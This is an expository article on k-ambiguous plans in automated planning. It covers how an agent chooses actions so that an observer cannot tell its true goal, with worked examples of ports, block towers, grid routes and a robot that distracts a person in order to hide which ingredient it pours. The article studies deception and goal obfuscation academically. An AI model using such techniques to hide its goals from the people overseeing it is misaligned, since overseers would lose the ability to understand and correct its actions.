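# k-ambiguous plans: judging a plan deceptive by counting the goals it could serve

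## Plans, observers and hidden goals

A k-ambiguous plan achieves its goal while leaving an observer with at least k goals that it might have served. The idea comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out what an agent (a robot, another program or a person) should do to achieve a result. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) proposed it in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* for settings such as reconnaissance and military intelligence, where an adversary can read the traces an agent leaves as it completes a task. They published a revised version under the same title (2019) at AAAI, one of the main conferences in the field. This kind of ambiguity is fairly easy to define, but whether it amounts to deception is harder to settle and depends on what the observer knows, sees and believes.

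### Classical planning

The simplest kind of planning problem, which researchers call classical, starts from a list of facts, or *fluents*, each true or false at any given moment. A *state* specifies whether each fact is true or false, and the problem begins in one known initial state. The goal specifies only some of the facts, so many states may satisfy it. For example, the goal "the red crate is aboard" is satisfied wherever the other crates are.

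The agent moves between states by performing actions. Each action *a* has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can perform it. It also has a list of facts it makes true, add(*a*), a list of facts it makes false, delete(*a*), and a cost. If the preconditions hold in state *s*, performing *a* always produces the state (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ delete(*a*). A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ⟩ that leads from the initial state to a state in which the goal holds, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions.

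To explain their idea, Kulkarni and colleagues use a port that loads and receives cargo while informants watch. A cut-down port of this kind needs only two crates and three actions:

| Action | Must hold beforehand | Becomes true | Stops being true | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load red | red in port | red aboard | red in port | 1 |
| Take delivery | delivery due | blue in port | delivery due | 1 |
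| Load blue | blue in port | blue aboard | blue in port | 1 |

At the start, the red crate is in port and a delivery of the blue crate is due. The port's managers want to end with the red crate aboard the ship and the blue one in port. They can load the red crate either before or after taking the delivery. The two plans have equal cost and end in the same state.

### What the observer knows

The observer in this framework knows the facts, the actions and what each action does. She also has a finite list of candidate goals. The list includes the true goal, the one the agent is pursuing, but she does not know which goal that is. Any other goal on the list is a decoy goal if the agent wants to keep it plausible.

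The observer does not see the actions themselves either. After each action she receives a signal, which an *observation function* assigns based on the action and the resulting state. She is uncertain because several combinations of action and state may share a signal. In the 2018 version, Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a robot arm stacking blocks, with sensors on the gripper and the table. The observer can tell whether the arm lifted a block from the table or from another block, but not which block it lifted.

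A plan's ambiguity depends partly on how coarse the observer's signals are. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), which restates the framework, describes a robot that fetches one of several medkits while an adversary tracks it through a coarse GPS sensor. A four-step route is enough to leave two medkits as possible goals. With finer signals, hiding the goal would be harder, and in some settings impossible. Signals that look uninformative can also reveal more than expected. Kulkarni and colleagues mention an attack in which an eavesdropper works out passwords from the time between keystrokes.

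### Belief states and posteriors

An observer can track her uncertainty by listing the states of the world that remain possible or by estimating how likely each candidate goal is.

The list is her *belief state*, which contains every state compatible with the signals so far and assigns them no probabilities. When a new signal arrives, she replaces the list with all the states the agent could have reached from a state on the old list by an action that produces that signal.

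Suppose that the informants at the port can report only "a crate went aboard" and "cargo arrived". If the managers load first, only the red crate is in port, so the observer knows which crate went aboard and her final belief state contains a single state. If they take the delivery first, both crates are in port before loading, and she can't tell which one went aboard. Her final belief state then contains two states, one with the red crate aboard and the blue in port, the other with the blue aboard and the red in port. Both orders use the same actions and leave the crates in the same places.

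A *posterior* is the set of probabilities that an observer gives to the candidate goals after receiving the signals. Suppose the observer at the port considers two candidate goals, one for each of those two final states, and initially thinks them equally likely. She hears that cargo arrived and that a crate then went aboard. Managers who wanted the blue crate aboard had to wait for the delivery, so she was certain to hear the reports in this order. Managers who wanted the red crate aboard could have used either order, and she might reasonably give each a chance of one half. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives ½ × 1 = ½ for blue and ½ × ½ = ¼ for red. Dividing each by their sum gives her posterior, which is two thirds for the blue crate, the wrong goal, and one third for the red.

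A second observer knows that this port always takes its deliveries first, so she learns nothing from the order of events and stays at one half for each goal. A third observer shares the first one's expectations about the order, but began with a probability of 9/10 for the red crate because the port usually ships red crates. She ends at 9/11, or about 82 percent, for red, the correct goal. All three have heard the same reports and hold the same belief state. Their posteriors differ because of their prior assumptions about the managers' aims and habits, which a belief state does not include.

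A posterior can favour the wrong goal, as the first observer's does, but a belief state always includes the true state as long as the observer's model of the agent is correct. Sreedharan and colleagues show this in a short proof about a related problem. The difference matters for deception because an observer who kept only a belief state, and never asked which of its members was likelier, could be badly uninformed, since it may include many other states, without being mistaken.

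### Judging the end and judging the way there

Kulkarni and colleagues assume an "offline" setting, in which the observer receives the signals only after the agent has finished. They judge a plan by the last belief state in the sequence and ignore what an observer might have concluded halfway through.

Whether the observer judges a plan as it unfolds or only once it is finished can make a large difference. Suppose the port also has a fourth action, unloading a crate, which the informants report as "a crate came off". The managers load the red crate, take the delivery, unload the red crate and load it again. At the end both crates are candidates, because both were in port before the final loading. The finished plan is as ambiguous as taking the delivery first, though it takes four actions instead of two. But an observer who followed the reports as they came in would have known after the first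 one that the red crate was aboard, and she could have had the ship stopped then.

For some purposes, then, one has to judge each step as it occurs. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) begins with a convoy escorting a VIP to one of five destinations, watched by someone who will send an assassin once the destination is clear. A route that looked ambiguous only in retrospect would not help the VIP. Masters and Sardina give the observer a posterior over the destinations at every point along the route. A step is truthful if the true destination is strictly more probable than each of the others, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie for first place counts as deceptive. They look for the *last deceptive point*, after which every remaining step is truthful, and prefer routes on which it comes late.

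A convoy could delay its last deceptive point indefinitely by driving in circles, so Masters and Sardina measure how late that point comes by how much closer the convoy has come to its destination. This is the length of the shortest route from the start to the destination, minus the length of the shortest route from the convoy's current position. Driving in circles does not increase this figure.

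They also assume that the observer sees the whole route, so a finished path cannot be deceptive, because the observer sees the convoy stop at its destination. Sreedharan and colleagues make the same point about robots. A robot could fool an observer who sees everything until the end only by finishing at a decoy goal, and it would then have failed at its task. The goal can stay ambiguous after the plan is finished only if the observer sees just part of what happens, which is the case that Kulkarni and colleagues study. The two approaches are therefore less directly comparable than they look, since the first concerns how long an observer who sees everything can be kept from knowing the goal, and the second concerns what an observer who sees little can work out afterwards.

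### Hiding the real and showing the false

Masters and Sardina take their general idea of deception from Bell and Whaley's *Cheating and Deception* (1991, first published in 1982), which sets out a theory meant to cover stage magic, warfare, sport and animal camouflage. Bell and Whaley define deception as "the advantageous distortion of perceived reality" and divide it into hiding the real, usually called *dissimulation*, and showing the false, usually called *simulation*.

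Hiding and showing each take three forms. A deceiver can hide something by masking it so that it blends into its background, as a polar bear does on snow, by repackaging it as something else, as an insect does when it passes for a stick, or by dazzling the pursuer, as an octopus does with its ink. A deceiver can show something false by mimicking something real, by inventing something that does not exist (one anglerfish carries an imitation of a small swimming fish on the end of a filament), or by decoying, as a bird does when she flutters off as if injured to draw a predator from her nest.

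The managers who take their delivery before loading are masking. Bell and Whaley illustrate masking with a penny hidden among other pennies, which only the person who put it there can pick out. The red crate is hidden in much the same way, because the observer can't tell whether it is red or blue. The managers haven't put up a false label or sent a false report.

Bell and Whaley are not quite consistent about whether hiding of this sort counts as deception when it occurs alone. In the main text of their book, they treat hiding as a first level of deception that can stand by itself, and write that showing always involves hiding but hiding almost never involves showing. In his introduction to the later edition, however, Bell remarks that both are always present. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a review of research on human performance, follows the stricter reading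 in its summary of Whaley's theory, on which every deception has a part that hides and a part that shows. The Council also notes that Whaley sorted every magic trick on an exhaustive list into his categories, but that nobody had yet established whether other judges would sort them the same way. It would therefore be unwise to rely heavily on the theory to settle a borderline case.

When a plan leaves several goals consistent with what the observer saw, it is unclear whether the agent has deceived her or only left her uninformed. Bell and Whaley's definition supports both answers. The agent has gained an advantage by controlling what she perceives, which sounds like deception. But Bell and Whaley also say that the victim misperceives the world, and an observer who correctly concludes that either crate may be aboard has not misperceived anything.

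Kulkarni and colleagues call their aim *goal obfuscation*, meaning that the agent acts so that the observer cannot single out its true goal. In a later book with Sreedharan, two of them distinguish obfuscation, which confuses an adversary with several decoy goals, from deception, which makes one decoy seem more likely than the true goal. To obfuscate, an agent has to know what signals the observer will receive. To deceive in this sense, it also has to know how the observer infers goals from those signals, since the same signals may mislead one person and leave another undecided.

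The managers at the port carried out one plan, which was equally ambiguous for all three observers but affected them differently. By the book's standard, the managers deceived the first, who came to favour the blue crate. They left the second undecided and did not change the mind of the third, who still favoured red. Calling the plan deceptive therefore needs a further argument, either that keeping someone from the truth is already a way of deceiving her, or that this particular observer, given what she expected of the port, would come to believe that the wrong crate was the goal.

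## The definition and a worked count

Whether a plan is k-ambiguous depends on the observer's final belief state and her list of candidate goals. Kulkarni and colleagues define both in their *controlled observability planning problem*. The agent can control what the observer learns only by choosing its actions, because it cannot change which signal goes with which action.

### The formal problem

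The problem has four parts, ⟨*D*, 𝒢, Ω, *O*⟩:

- *D* is the planning domain, which consists of the facts, the actions and the initial state *I*.
- 𝒢 is the set of *n* candidate goals. One of them is the true goal, *G*_A, and the other *n* − 1 are decoys.
- Ω is the finite set of signals that the observer can receive.
- *O* is the observation function. It assigns exactly one signal to each pair of an action and the state it leads to, and may assign the same signal to many pairs.

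As before, the observer knows all of this except which candidate goal is the true one. Her sensors always produce the same signal for the same action and result.

Her first belief state, *b*₀, contains every state that would have produced the opening signal. If Γ(*s*, *a*) is the state that results from performing action *a* in state *s*, the next signal *o*ᵢ₊₁ changes her belief state from *b*ᵢ to

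*b*ᵢ₊₁ = {*s*′ : *s*′ = Γ(*s*, *a*) for some *s* in *b*ᵢ and some action *a* possible in *s*, and *O*(*a*, *s*′) = *o*ᵢ₊₁}.

Now take a plan π with *T* actions, so that *b*_T is the observer's final belief state. The plan is k-ambiguous if it meets two conditions:

1. Γ(*I*, π) ⊨ *G*_A
2. |{*G* ∈ 𝒢 : *s* ⊨ *G* for some *s* ∈ *b*_T}| ≥ *k*, where 1 ≤ *k* ≤ *n*

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". The first condition is that the plan reaches the true goal. The second is that at least *k* candidate goals each hold in at least one state of the final belief state.

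The word "some" makes the second condition fairly easy to meet. A decoy goal needs only one state in its favour, possibly one the agent never came near. The state can differ between decoys. Because the condition is "at least *k*", a 3-ambiguous plan is also 2-ambiguous.

### Counting at the port

The simplified port in the previous section had only two crates, so it could never leave more than two possible goals. In Kulkarni and colleagues' example, new cargo may include several kinds of crate. A version with three colours is enough to show how the count works.

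The port holds one red crate. Its managers can receive one more crate, choosing red, blue or green, and they can load one crate onto the ship. The informants report only "received" or "loaded". The observer knows what was in port at the start, and her three candidate goals are a red, a blue or a green crate aboard the ship. The true goal is red.

Suppose the managers load first. When the observer hears "loaded", she knows the red crate went aboard, since it is the only one that could have. When she then hears "received", three states are possible, because the new crate in port may be red, blue or green. But a red crate is aboard in all three, so only one candidate goal remains.

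Suppose they receive first. After "received", the port may hold two red crates, a red and a blue, or a red and a green. After "loaded", five final states are possible:

| Received | Loaded | Left in port | Candidate goal satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Red | Red aboard |
| Blue | Red | Blue | Red aboard |
| Green | Red | Green | Red aboard |
| Blue | Blue | Red | Blue aboard |
| Green | Green | Red | Green aboard |

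The managers' real plan is one of the first three rows. All three candidate goals remain possible under each of those rows, so the plan is 3-ambiguous, the maximum with three candidates.

A red crate is aboard in three of the five states, but the definition gives red no extra weight for that. This makes some sense, because the number of states depends on how finely one describes the port. The table treats two red crates as interchangeable. If each crate had a serial number, the first row would split in two, according to which red crate went aboard, and there would be six final states but still three goals.

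The port example also helps explain why the wording of the definition changed. In the 2018 version, Kulkarni and colleagues wrote the second condition as |*b*_T ∩ 𝒢| ≥ *k*, the number of members that the belief state and the goal set have in common. Taken literally, this fails because the members of a belief state are complete descriptions of the world, whereas a goal usually mentions only a few facts, so the two sets will usually have no members in common. If 𝒢 is instead read as the set of all states that satisfy at least one candidate goal, as the union signs between the goals in both versions suggest, the formula counts states rather than goals. Loading first would then score three, because three final states have a red crate aboard, even though the observer knows exactly which goal the managers achieved. Receiving first would score five, although the list has only three goals. The 2019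 wording avoids both problems by counting goals and using the states only to decide which goals to count.

### The same definition in terms of trajectories

The definition has an equivalent form that is often easier to use by hand. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions that starts in a state the observer initially thought possible and in which each action is possible where it occurs. After any number of signals, the observer's belief state is exactly the set of states where trajectories with those signals can end. This is true at the start, and it stays true because each update extends every trajectory by every action that fits the new signal.

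A candidate goal remains possible exactly when some trajectory produces the same signals as the agent's own and ends in a state where that goal holds. A plan is k-ambiguous when such trajectories exist for *k* different goals, including the true goal, which the agent's own trajectory reaches. The trajectories need not all be different, because one trajectory may end in a state that satisfies several goals.

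All these trajectories have the same length because each action produces one signal. Even an action that nobody notices counts as a step. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019), a later paper on agents with two audiences, represents silence by a dummy signal, so the observer always knows how many actions the agent has taken. An observer who could not count the steps would also have to consider longer and shorter trajectories, which might leave her with more possible goals.

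*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey of research on agents that reveal or hide their intentions, also describes k-ambiguity in terms of the plans that fit the observations. It treats earlier work by Keren, Gal and Karpas on privacy-preserving plans as the special case *k* = 2. In that work, the agent picks one decoy goal and makes its actions indistinguishable from pursuing it for as long as it can.

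The 2018 version of the framework includes a toy-block example that can be checked this way. A robot arm faces a tower with B on top, then C, then A, then D on the table. The true goal is to have A on B, the decoys are B on C and D on C, and the arm must keep all three plausible. With the sensors described in the previous section, the observer can tell lifting from stacking or putting down, and the table from another block, but can't identify the block.

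The quickest plan takes six actions. The arm puts B on the table, puts C on the table, and moves A from D to B. This leaves only the true goal, since no trajectory with the same signals gets B or D on top of C. The plan that Kulkarni and colleagues print carries on for another six actions. The arm lifts C and puts it down, lifts D and puts it down, then lifts C again and stacks it on D. The signals from the last two actions are "lifted from the table" and "stacked", and they now fit three stories:

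- The arm put A on B, and finally stacked C on D. This is what happened, and it satisfies the true goal.
- The arm put A on B, and finally stacked D on C.
- The arm put A back on D, and finally stacked B on C.

All three goals therefore remain possible. The four actions in the middle, in which the arm lifts two blocks and puts them straight down again, are unnecessary, since the other eight actions would be consistent with the same three goals. Kulkarni and colleagues remark that ambiguous plans tend to include "time-wasting" actions. Some extra work is necessary here, but the definition doesn't limit how much a plan may waste.

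The same version also lets the agent fake signals with "pretend" actions, which produce the signal of a real action but change nothing in the world. If the port's managers could fake a delivery, they could have their informants report "received" when no new cargo had arrived, and then load the red crate. The observer knows what the managers can do, so she would add a sixth final state to the table, with a red crate aboard and nothing left in port. Three goals would remain, as before, so the plan's score would not change, although in Bell and Whaley's terms the managers would now be showing something false as well as hiding something real.

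### What changes the count

Every plan that reaches its goal is 1-ambiguous, because the observer's final belief state always includes the real state, as the previous section noted, and the true goal holds there. The definition can therefore exclude a successful plan only when *k* is at least 2. If only one candidate goal is left, it must be the true one.

The same plan can have different counts for different observers. In an example from Kulkarni and colleagues' *Signaling Friends*, a truck has to deliver two of four packages. Factory A holds two of the packages and factory B holds the other two. The six possible pairs are the candidate goals. An adversary learns only that the truck has loaded a package, while an ally also learns which factory it came from. If the truck takes both packages from A, the ally knows which pair it has, but the adversary still has six possibilities. If it takes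 one from each factory, the adversary has six possibilities and the ally has four. Kulkarni and colleagues score such plans by the adversary's count minus the ally's, divided by *n* − 1, which gives 1 for the first plan and 0.4 for the second.

The other extreme is an observer who knows the initial state and can distinguish every action and every result. Her final belief state contains only the state the agent reached, so only goals true in that state count. In the port example, the count is always one, because only one crate is aboard. The agent can get a higher count only if a decoy goal is compatible with the true one, and then it has to achieve both.

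Kulkarni and colleagues' second blocks example comes close to this. The initial tower and the goals are the same, but the sensor now identifies the block in the gripper. The printed plan again has twelve actions, and the arm ends by building a new tower with A on B and B on C, which satisfies both the true goal and one decoy. They present it as a plan for *k* = 3, but by their own definition only two goals remain. The observer sees the arm lift C, so nothing was on top of C at that point. The arm never touches D afterwards, so D cannot have ended up on C.

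Overlapping goals cause a different difficulty. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that goals usually leave many facts open and so need not exclude one another. Suppose the observer at the port instead lists these three goals: a red crate aboard; a red crate aboard and a blue one in port; and a red crate aboard and a green one in port. Loading first is now a 3-ambiguous plan. The observer can't tell which goal the managers had, but she is certain that a red crate is on the ship. If the managers wanted to hide that fact, they have failed.

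Database privacy researchers, from whom Kulkarni and colleagues borrowed the idea, ran into much the same problem. A published table is *k-anonymous* if every record matches at least *k* − 1 others in the details that could identify a person. But if all *k* matching patients have the same disease, someone who knows that a neighbour is among them learns his diagnosis without identifying his record. A further requirement, *l-diversity*, prevents this by making the sensitive entries in each matching group vary. The definition of a k-ambiguous plan has no similar requirement for goals.

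Lengthening the list of goals can also change the verdict. With the original three goals, one remains if the managers load first. If "a blue crate in port" and "a green crate in port" are added to the list, three remain, as many as receiving first left on the original list, although the managers have done nothing differently and the observer has learned nothing new. Adding a goal never lowers the count, and adding one that no trajectory could satisfy, such as a yellow crate aboard, leaves it unchanged. The higher count reflects the observer's uncertainty about the managers' aim only if she had really wondered whether they wanted a blue or green crate in port, and not if an analyst added those goals to reach a target count.

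Kulkarni and colleagues allow for some of this. They call the number of remaining goals a simple measure of *goal diversity* and note that another measure could replace it, in which case a plan would have to leave goals that are at least *k* diverse by that measure. For instance, one might count only goals that exclude one another. The overlapping list would then score two instead of three, since a single delivery cannot leave both a blue and a green crate in port. That score is better, but still too high if the red crate was the secret. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest replacing the count with a function of how much the observer cares about each goal, because the observer may need to recognise some activities far more than others. Neither paper works out such a measure, which would need information about the observer that the four parts of the planning problem do not include.

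### Legible, diverse and similar plans

The framework is meant for friendly observers as well as hostile ones, and Kulkarni and colleagues define three related kinds of plan.

A *j-legible* plan reaches the true goal and leaves at most *j* candidate goals in the final belief state. An agent would use such a plan to let a teammate know what it is doing without telling her. When *j* = 1, she knows the goal. The plan that loads first at the port is 1-legible with the original list.

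A plan that leaves the observer with exactly two possible goals is both 2-ambiguous and 2-legible, so ambiguous and legible plans are not opposites. One of the blocks examples shows this. For the sensor that identifies the block, Kulkarni and colleagues give an eight-action 2-legible plan. It ends with the same tower as the twelve-action plan they present as ambiguous, and it leaves the observer with the same two goals.

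The other two definitions apply when the observer already knows the goal, so the agent can hide or reveal only how it reached it. Both use the set of all plans that fit the observer's successive belief states, and every plan in the set must reach the goal. They also need a measure of how different two plans are. The simplest, *action distance*, is one minus the ratio of the number of actions the plans share to the number of distinct actions that appear in either.

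- An *ℓ-diverse* plan leaves at least ℓ plans in the set, with every two of them at least a distance *d* apart.
- An *m-similar* plan leaves at least *m* plans in the set, with no two of them more than *d* apart.

Both ℓ and *m* must be at least two.

Loading first gives away the managers' goal but hides part of their plan. The observer learns that the goal was a red crate aboard, but three plans still fit the reports, because the managers may have received a red, a blue or a green crate afterwards. Any two of these plans contain three different actions between them and share only one, loading the red crate, so their distance is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. In their 2019 experiments, Kulkarni and colleagues required a distance of at least 0.25 for diverse plans and at most 0.50 for similar ones. By those standards, loading first is 3-diverse and not 3-similar. Chakraborti and colleagues note that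 hiding the goal need not hide the plan, and vice versa. They add that the diversity and similarity requirements could also be applied to goals, which would be similar to the safeguard that the database researchers added.

The definition of an m-similar plan excludes any plan whose every action the observer can reconstruct, because only one plan would then fit the signals and *m* must be at least two. This is odd, since the definition is supposed to describe plans whose steps are easy for the observer to work out, and a plan she can fully reconstruct is the easiest case.

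Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, define legibility as a matter of degree. They measure how close the observer's probabilities for the candidate goals are to complete certainty about the true one. They can also average this over every stage of a plan, giving more weight to the early steps if the observer needs to know the goal soon. Whether a plan is j-legible or k-ambiguous depends only on the last belief state, so a robot that made its goal clear at the first step would score no better than one that did so at the last.

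### A robot with sugar and salt

Kulkarni and colleagues demonstrated both goal-related definitions in 2018 with a Fetch, a wheeled robot with a single arm. The robot was preparing a recipe, and a person played the observer. The two candidate goals were sugar in the cup and salt in the cup, and the true goal was sugar. The robot's table held a labelled container of salt and an unlabelled container of sugar, but the person did not know what was in the unlabelled one. A second table held a labelled container of sugar.

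The robot hid its goal by asking the person to stir, then picking up the unlabelled container and pouring from it. In the planning model, the request to stir makes the person inattentive, and while she is inattentive, the observation function gives the same signal, "picked up an ingredient", whatever the robot picks up. She therefore receives signals that she is inattentive, that the robot picked up an ingredient and that it poured one. A trajectory that ends with salt in the cup would have produced the same three signals, so the plan could serve two goals and is 2-ambiguous.

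To make its goal clear, the robot asked the person to pass the labelled sugar, then picked it up and poured. In the model, this request makes her attentive, and the later signals are "picked up sugar" and "poured sugar". Only one goal remains possible, so the plan is 1-legible.

The demonstration shows why the observation function depends on the resulting state as well as on the action. Whether the person is paying attention is part of the state, and the robot can change it. In the port and blocks examples, the agent exploited signals that were already coarse, whereas here the robot first makes them coarser.

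The robot could carry out both plans, but the ambiguity comes from the way Kulkarni and colleagues described the actions. In their model, a person who is asked to stir always stops watching and never sees the container. They filmed the two plans but did not report what the person thought had gone into the cup. The observer in the definition knows every action the robot can take and what each one does, so she would know that a request to stir is a way of distracting her. A real person would probably assume that the recipe needed stirring, and would then have a false belief about why the robot had asked, even if she had no idea whether the cup contained sugar or salt. The count would be two whether or not she saw through the request.

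## What plan recognition adds: when a goal counts as still plausible

A k-ambiguous plan has to leave *k* goals that the observer cannot rule out, so the count depends on how she rules goals out. Kulkarni and colleagues count a goal as still plausible if it holds in some state the observer thinks possible after the last signal. Other observers might use a different test. For instance, an airport guard has to judge which gate a traveller is heading for before he gets there, and she will probably discount a gate if he is walking away from it.

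Goal recognition means inferring an agent's goal from its actions. Plan recognition also covers inferring the plan, though many researchers use the two names interchangeably. Traditional programs compared an agent's actions with a library of known plans. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a planner, which works out what a sensible agent would do to achieve each candidate goal. The observer can then compare this with what the agent did, but she has to assume something about how efficient the agent is, which the definition of a k-ambiguous plan doesn't require.

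### Four readings of "plausible"

Let *O* be what the observer has seen so far, *c*(*G*) the cost of the cheapest plan for a goal *G*, and *c*(*G*, *O*) the cost of the cheapest plan for *G* that fits *O*. She could count *G* as plausible if it is:

- *Achieved*: *G* holds in at least one state of her belief state.
- *Reachable*: some sequence of actions leads to *G* from at least one state of her belief state.
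- *Optimal*: *c*(*G*, *O*) = *c*(*G*), so at least one of the cheapest plans for *G* fits what she has seen.
- *Probable*: *P*(*G* | *O*) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold of her choosing.

Kulkarni and colleagues use the achievement test and apply it only at the end of the plan. The reachability test is more lenient, because an agent that has already achieved a goal can reach it by doing nothing. If the agent can undo all its actions, this test never excludes a goal that was reachable at the start.

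Ramírez and Geffner proposed the optimality test. Their observer may miss some actions, so a plan fits what she saw if it contains the observed actions in the same order, with any others in between. In one of their examples, an agent takes apart a tower of six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees it lift T off A, lift R off E, and pick T up from the table. The shortest plan for each word takes 14 actions, but only "tray" has a 14-action plan that includes all three observed actions, so only "tray" passes the test.

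To check this automatically, Ramírez and Geffner add a new fact to the planning problem for each observed action. The fact becomes true only when the agent performs that action after the earlier observed ones. They then compare the cost of achieving the goal alone with the cost of achieving the goal and all the new facts. In their experiments with block words, each with about 20 candidate words, an average of 10.3 words remained plausible when the observer saw a tenth of the actions. The average fell to 1.24 when she saw all of them, so even a full view of the plan sometimes left more than one plausible goal.

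The optimality test can't show that one remaining goal is likelier than another, and a single wasteful action may be enough to exclude the true goal. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the test with a posterior. They assume that the likelihood of a plan falls exponentially with its cost:

*P*(*O* | *G*) ∝ exp(−β *c*(*G*, *O*)) and *P*(not *O* | *G*) ∝ exp(−β *c*(*G*, not *O*))

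Here *c*(*G*, not *O*) is the cost of the cheapest plan for *G* that does not fit *O*, and β is a positive number that is higher if the observer expects the agent to be more economical. Since the two probabilities must add up to one,

*P*(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ = *c*(*G*, *O*) − *c*(*G*, not *O*).

Combining this likelihood with the priors gives the posterior probability of each goal. Ramírez and Geffner counted the goals that tied for most likely and did not set a threshold. A threshold is more useful for measuring ambiguity, because a goal can be plausible without being the most likely.

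Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, simplified the method for an agent that moves around a map. For an agent that started at *s* and is now at *n*, the cost difference for a goal *g* is

*c*(*n*, *g*) − *c*(*s*, *g*),

the cost from the current place to the goal minus the cost from the start to the goal. The lower it is, the likelier the goal. The formula leaves out the cost of the journey so far, which is the same for every goal and so cannot affect their order. An observer who knows where the agent started therefore needs to know only where it is now, and she can work out the ranking for every place on the map in advance.

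If the goals have equal priors and *P*(*G* | *O*) is proportional to exp(−β × cost difference), three of the readings are closely related. With β near zero, all reachable goals get almost the same probability. With a very large β, almost all the probability goes to the goals with the lowest cost difference. These are the goals that pass the optimality test, if any do. By choosing a value in between, an observer decides how much inefficiency to tolerate.

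### One grid, four counts

*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) uses a grid in which a robot starts at (2, 0), the middle of the bottom row, and heads for one of the top corners. The version here labels the corners A, at (0, 4), and C, at (4, 4), and adds a third goal, B, at (2, 4), directly above the start. Every cell is open, and the observer sees every move. Each move takes the robot one cell up, down, left or right and costs 1. The true goal is A.

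The robot can go up four cells and then left two, or left two cells and then up four. Both routes take 6 moves, which is the minimum. A and C are each 6 moves from the start, and B is 4 moves from it.

After *t* moves up, where *t* is at most 4, the robot is *t* moves closer to each goal. The cost difference is −*t* for all three, so with equal priors each has a posterior of one third. If it goes left first, it is 5 moves from A, 5 from B and 7 from C after one move. The cost differences are then −1, +1 and +1. With β = 1 and probability proportional to exp(−cost difference), the posterior for A is

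*e* / (*e* + 2*e*⁻¹) ≈ 0.79,

and B and C have about 0.11 each. With a threshold of 0.2, the counts are:

| Reading | Up first, after 4 moves | Left first, after 1 move | Either route, after 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 1 (B) | 0 | 1 (A) |
| Reachable | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Optimal | 3 | 1 (A) | 1 (A) |
| Probable | 3 | 1 (A) | 1 (A) |

Both routes are only 1-ambiguous by Kulkarni and colleagues' definition, because the observer sees the robot end at A. Their test was not meant for the middle of a plan. As the table shows, after four moves up it counts only B, where the robot happens to be, and not the true goal.

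If a goal counts as plausible whenever the robot can still reach it, all three goals remain plausible throughout, since the robot can always turn back. This test becomes more informative if the observer knows the robot has fuel for only six moves. After one move to the left, C is then out of reach, so only A and B remain plausible.

The count of probable goals depends heavily on the threshold. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.2, all three goals would still count as probable after the first move to the left, although A is more than seven times as likely as either of the others. β matters too, since the posterior for A would be 0.96 with β = 2 and 0.38 with β = 0.1.

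In these counts, the observer does not assume that the robot stops once it reaches its goal. If she does assume this, she can exclude B when the robot passes through it. Two goals are then still reachable, and after the fifth move the posterior for A is 0.88 instead of 0.79. When the robot stops at A, the count is one on every reading. Without the assumption, B and C each keep a posterior of about 2 percent even at the end, because the robot might only be passing through A. In their work on deceptive routes, Masters and Sardina avoid this by having the observer see the agent stop.

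The posterior of one third for each goal after four moves up also depends on the simplified formula. Ramírez and Geffner's formula would favour B. The only cheapest route to B is straight up, and any other costs at least 6, so Δ is 4 − 6 = −2. A and C each have equally cheap routes that start differently, so their Δ is 0. With β = 1, the posterior is 0.47 for B and 0.27 each for A and C. Masters and Sardina proved that the two formulas can differ in this way only when every cheapest route to some goal passes through the places where the observer saw the agent. They consider this case unimportant, and it never came up in their randomly generated problems. But an agent trying to hide its goal might well choose such a route, as this one does.

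A third way of calculating the posterior favours B even more. Suppose the observer thinks that the robot picks at random among the shortest routes to its goal. A and C each have 15 shortest routes, only one of which begins with four moves up, so the likelihood of those moves is 1 for B and 1/15 each for A and C. Her posterior for B is then 15/17, or 88 percent. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that their method does not add up the probabilities of different plans for the same goal. They justify this as an approximation that works when the optimal plan is much likelier than the rest, but on an open grid many plans tie for optimal.

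The robot's first four moves can therefore leave one observer undecided between three goals and another almost sure of the wrong goal, even though both assume the robot takes a shortest route. For the second observer, going up first would be closer to what Bell and Whaley call "showing the false" than to "hiding the real".

### How long the goal stays hidden

Going up first hides the robot's goal for four moves, but an observer who looks only at the end of the plan ignores this. In *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas define the *worst-case distinctiveness* of an environment as the largest number of steps an agent can take while its behaviour still fits more than one goal. This is the worst case for the observer, who wants to know the goal early. The agent must follow a "legal" plan, usually an optimal plan for its goal or one within a fixed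 margin of optimal.

If the observer sees everything, the worst-case distinctiveness of two goals *G*′ and *G*″ is

wcd(*G*′, *G*″) = max{*n* : a legal plan for *G*′ and a legal plan for *G*″ share their first *n* actions},

and the figure for the environment is the highest for any pair. On the grid with only A and C as goals, it is 4, as Pozanco and colleagues point out. Adding B does not change it. The measure compares goals in pairs, so four moves that hide the goal among three candidates score the same as four that hide it between two.

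Keren and colleagues also allow for observers who see less, since an action in their model may produce one of several signals or none. A path counts as ambiguous if at least one of the signal sequences it might produce also fits another goal. Worst-case distinctiveness is therefore the longest an agent can hope to hide its goal, and the observer may recognise the goal sooner if the sensors happen to produce a more revealing signal. An agent in Kulkarni and colleagues' framework doesn't have this problem, because it knows which signal each action will produce.

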